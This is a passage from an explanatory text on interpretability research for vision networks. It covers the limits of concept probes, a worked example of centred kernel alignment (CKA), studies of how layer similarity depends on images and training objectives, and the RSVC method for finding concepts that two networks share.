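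The amount of training data is a more serious problem. Places365 has about 4,900 training photographs per scene class, and the network could adjust all its weights to fit them. A concept needed only a little over ten examples, and its probe could adjust only one set of weights on top of frozen features. Concepts may therefore seem harder to learn partly because they had fewer examples. A fairer test would use the same frozen features and the same number of photographs for every concept and scene.

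Small objects have a further disadvantage because the probes use the layer before the classifier, where each unit's map has been reduced to a single average. If a unit responds to a cup at only one of 49 positions, the average is 1/49 of that response, and small responses elsewhere can easily hide it.

Even a fair comparison wouldn't rule out that the network uses the concept. It might detect a toilet in an earlier layer, use it to recognise the bathroom and keep little trace of it in the last layer. The removal experiments are better evidence of whether a network uses a concept. They showed that a Places365 AlexNet relies on a bed unit to recognise bedrooms, and this result doesn't depend on what a probe can learn about beds from the final features.

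The result is still a good reason to distrust explanations that include concepts like "door frame", which scored 2.8. Long lists of concepts don't help people much either. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked people which concepts on a list appeared in a photograph. Participants found 71.7% of those present when the list had eight concepts, and 56.8% when it had 32.

### One number for the similarity of two layers

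A probe needs labelled images and tests one set of classes at a time. *Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) compares two layers directly, without labels. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed it for comparing neural networks.

To calculate it, run the same images through both networks. Put the first layer's values in a table *X* with one row per image and one column per unit, and the second layer's values in a table *Y*. Subtract the average from each column. Then

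CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

The table *Y*ᵀ*X* has one entry for each pair of units, one from each network. Each entry is the product of the two units' values, summed over all images. The bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 0 when no unit in one layer has any linear relation to a unit in the other, and 1 when the layers are the same apart from a rotation and a change of scale.

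Here are two invented networks with two units each, after subtracting the averages:

| Photograph | Object network, units 1 and 2 | Scene network, units 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Beagle | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Poodle | 1, −1 | 1, 0 |
| Kitchen | −1, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Bedroom | −1, 0 | −1, −1 |

Unit 1 separates dogs from rooms in both networks. Unit 2 separates the two breeds in the object network and the two rooms in the scene network. Across the two networks, the products of the first units add up to 4, and the other three pairs of units give 0, so the numerator is 4² = 16. Within each network, the squared values add up to 4 for unit 1 and 2 for unit 2, so each of the two terms in the denominator is √(4² + 2²) = √20. The CKA is 16/20, or 0.8.

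CKA gives more weight to strong responses. If the second unit in each network had values twice as large, the CKA would fall to 16/80, or 0.2, although each network would still make the same distinctions. The result also depends on which images are used. On the two dogs alone, the object network would give different values and the scene network would give identical ones, so the agreement would disappear.

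CKA does not depend on which unit does what, so an AlexNet layer and a rotated copy of it would have a CKA of 1. It therefore measures something quite different from the number of units with a clear label.

Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA on ten networks with the same design but different random starts. For each layer in one network, the most similar layer in another should be the one at the same depth. CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with at most 45.4% for the older measures they tried.

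They then compared networks trained on CIFAR-100 with networks trained on CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with only 10 classes. Only the early layers were similar. Untrained networks were much less similar to the trained ones, so the early similarity comes from training, not just from the shared design. This matches the earlier finding that the ImageNet and Places AlexNets barely differ in which photographs activate pool2 but have opposite preferences in fc7.

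Another of their results suggests why the last layers differ. Just before the classifier, two networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, agreed in only about ten of 64 directions. If that layer mainly holds the distinctions between training classes, an ImageNet network and a Places network should have little in common there, because they share almost no classes.

### Similarity depends on the images and on how the model was trained

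*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* used CKA to measure the similarity between every pair of 64 vision models on each image collection. For any two collections, it then measured the correlation between the two lists of similarities. A correlation of 1 would mean that the pairs that are most alike on one collection are also most alike on the other.

The average correlation was 0.756, so the ranking of the pairs mostly carries over from one collection to another, but not reliably enough to base a comparison on a single set of photographs. Results for aircraft and medical images were especially different from those for the other collections. Similar accuracy doesn't imply similar layers, since many pairs of models that were both accurate on ImageNet had a low CKA.

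Models trained without labels gave the most consistent similarities. The researchers conclude that the training objective (labels, captions or neither) matters more than the training data. They acknowledge that this is hard to establish with these models, because the objective and the data usually change together. None of the models trained on captions used ImageNet, and all nine models trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version with about 21,000 classes, learned from labels.

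The models also used only large, varied training sets. In a separate test, less varied training data noticeably affected consistency. The claim that data matters little may therefore not apply to a switch from photographs of objects to photographs of scenes.

None of the 64 models was trained on Places, and Kornblith and colleagues compared only the two CIFAR datasets. To measure the similarity of ImageNet and Places networks in the same way, one could train several copies of one design on each dataset from different random starts. Comparing two ImageNet networks would show how much difference the random start makes at each layer. If their CKA at some layer were 0.9, and the CKA between an ImageNet network and a Places network were 0.6, the change of dataset would account for the 0.3 drop. Repeating the measurement on object photographs, scene photographs and a mixture would show how much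 the result depends on the images.

The same difficulty arises when researchers use sparse autoencoders to compare newer models. CLIP learned from 400 million pictures with captions, while DINOv2, another vision transformer, learned from 142 million pictures without labels or captions. If an autoencoder finds a latent for birthday parties in CLIP and none in DINOv2, the reason could be the captions, the pictures, or a difference in how well the two autoencoders fit. To isolate the effect of the data, researchers would have to train the same kind of model with the same objective on two sets of pictures.

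### Which concepts two networks share

CKA doesn't reveal what two layers disagree about. A method called RSVC, from Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, compares networks one concept at a time:

1. Collect the photographs that either network assigns to a certain class, and cut them into patches.
2. Run the patches through the first network and break its activations down into ten patterns. Each pattern is a mixture of units, and each patch gets a value for how strongly it shows the pattern. These patterns are the "concepts".
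3. Train a linear model to predict those values from the second network's activations.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the actual values. A high correlation means that the second network also holds the concept, even if it has no single unit for it.

The concepts start without names, and people interpret them by looking at the patches. The patches that show a concept most strongly can be misleading, because two networks may agree on those and disagree on all the others. Kondapaneni and colleagues therefore also show patches where the prediction is much too high or much too low.

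They tested the method on two ResNet-18s trained to recognise birds. For one network, they added a pink square to 70% of the pictures of the common eider, a duck. For the other, they added it to half the pictures of every species, so that it didn't help identify any of them. RSVC found a pink-square concept in the first network that the second network's activations couldn't predict (the similarity was about 0). Other eider concepts, such as the bird's black and white pattern, were still very similar in the two networks.

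The main experiments compared four pairs of networks, and most concepts had a similarity above 0.6. Some exceptions affected a network's answers. For the class "barbell", a ResNet-50 had a concept for hands lifting a bar. The values predicted for this concept from a small vision transformer were too high for pictures of weight plates and too low for pictures of people, so the transformer doesn't seem to represent the concept separately.

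These four pairs differ in size, design or training objective, but all the networks were first trained on ImageNet, so they can't show what a different dataset would do. A smaller experiment in the appendix comes closer to testing this. Kondapaneni and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on bird photographs and another on the same photographs plus a collection of cars. The second network had a concept for the racing stripe on a Shelby Mustang and another for features typical of Mercedes cars. The bird network could reproduce neither, and it sometimes confused the racing stripe with the colour blue. It had concepts of its own that responded to cars of a particular colour, such as orange or yellow.

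The design and the objective stayed the same, so the added car images and their labels most likely caused the new concepts. The bird network also responded to coloured cars, which shows that a network can respond to objects it was never trained to label, much as Places networks have units for beds.

RSVC cannot yet compare an ImageNet network with a Places network, because it chooses photographs by the class that the networks predict, and these two predict from different lists of classes. Using one fixed set of photographs for both, half of objects and half of scenes, would solve this. The concepts that only one network could reproduce would then show what each kind of training adds, including anything spread over several units.
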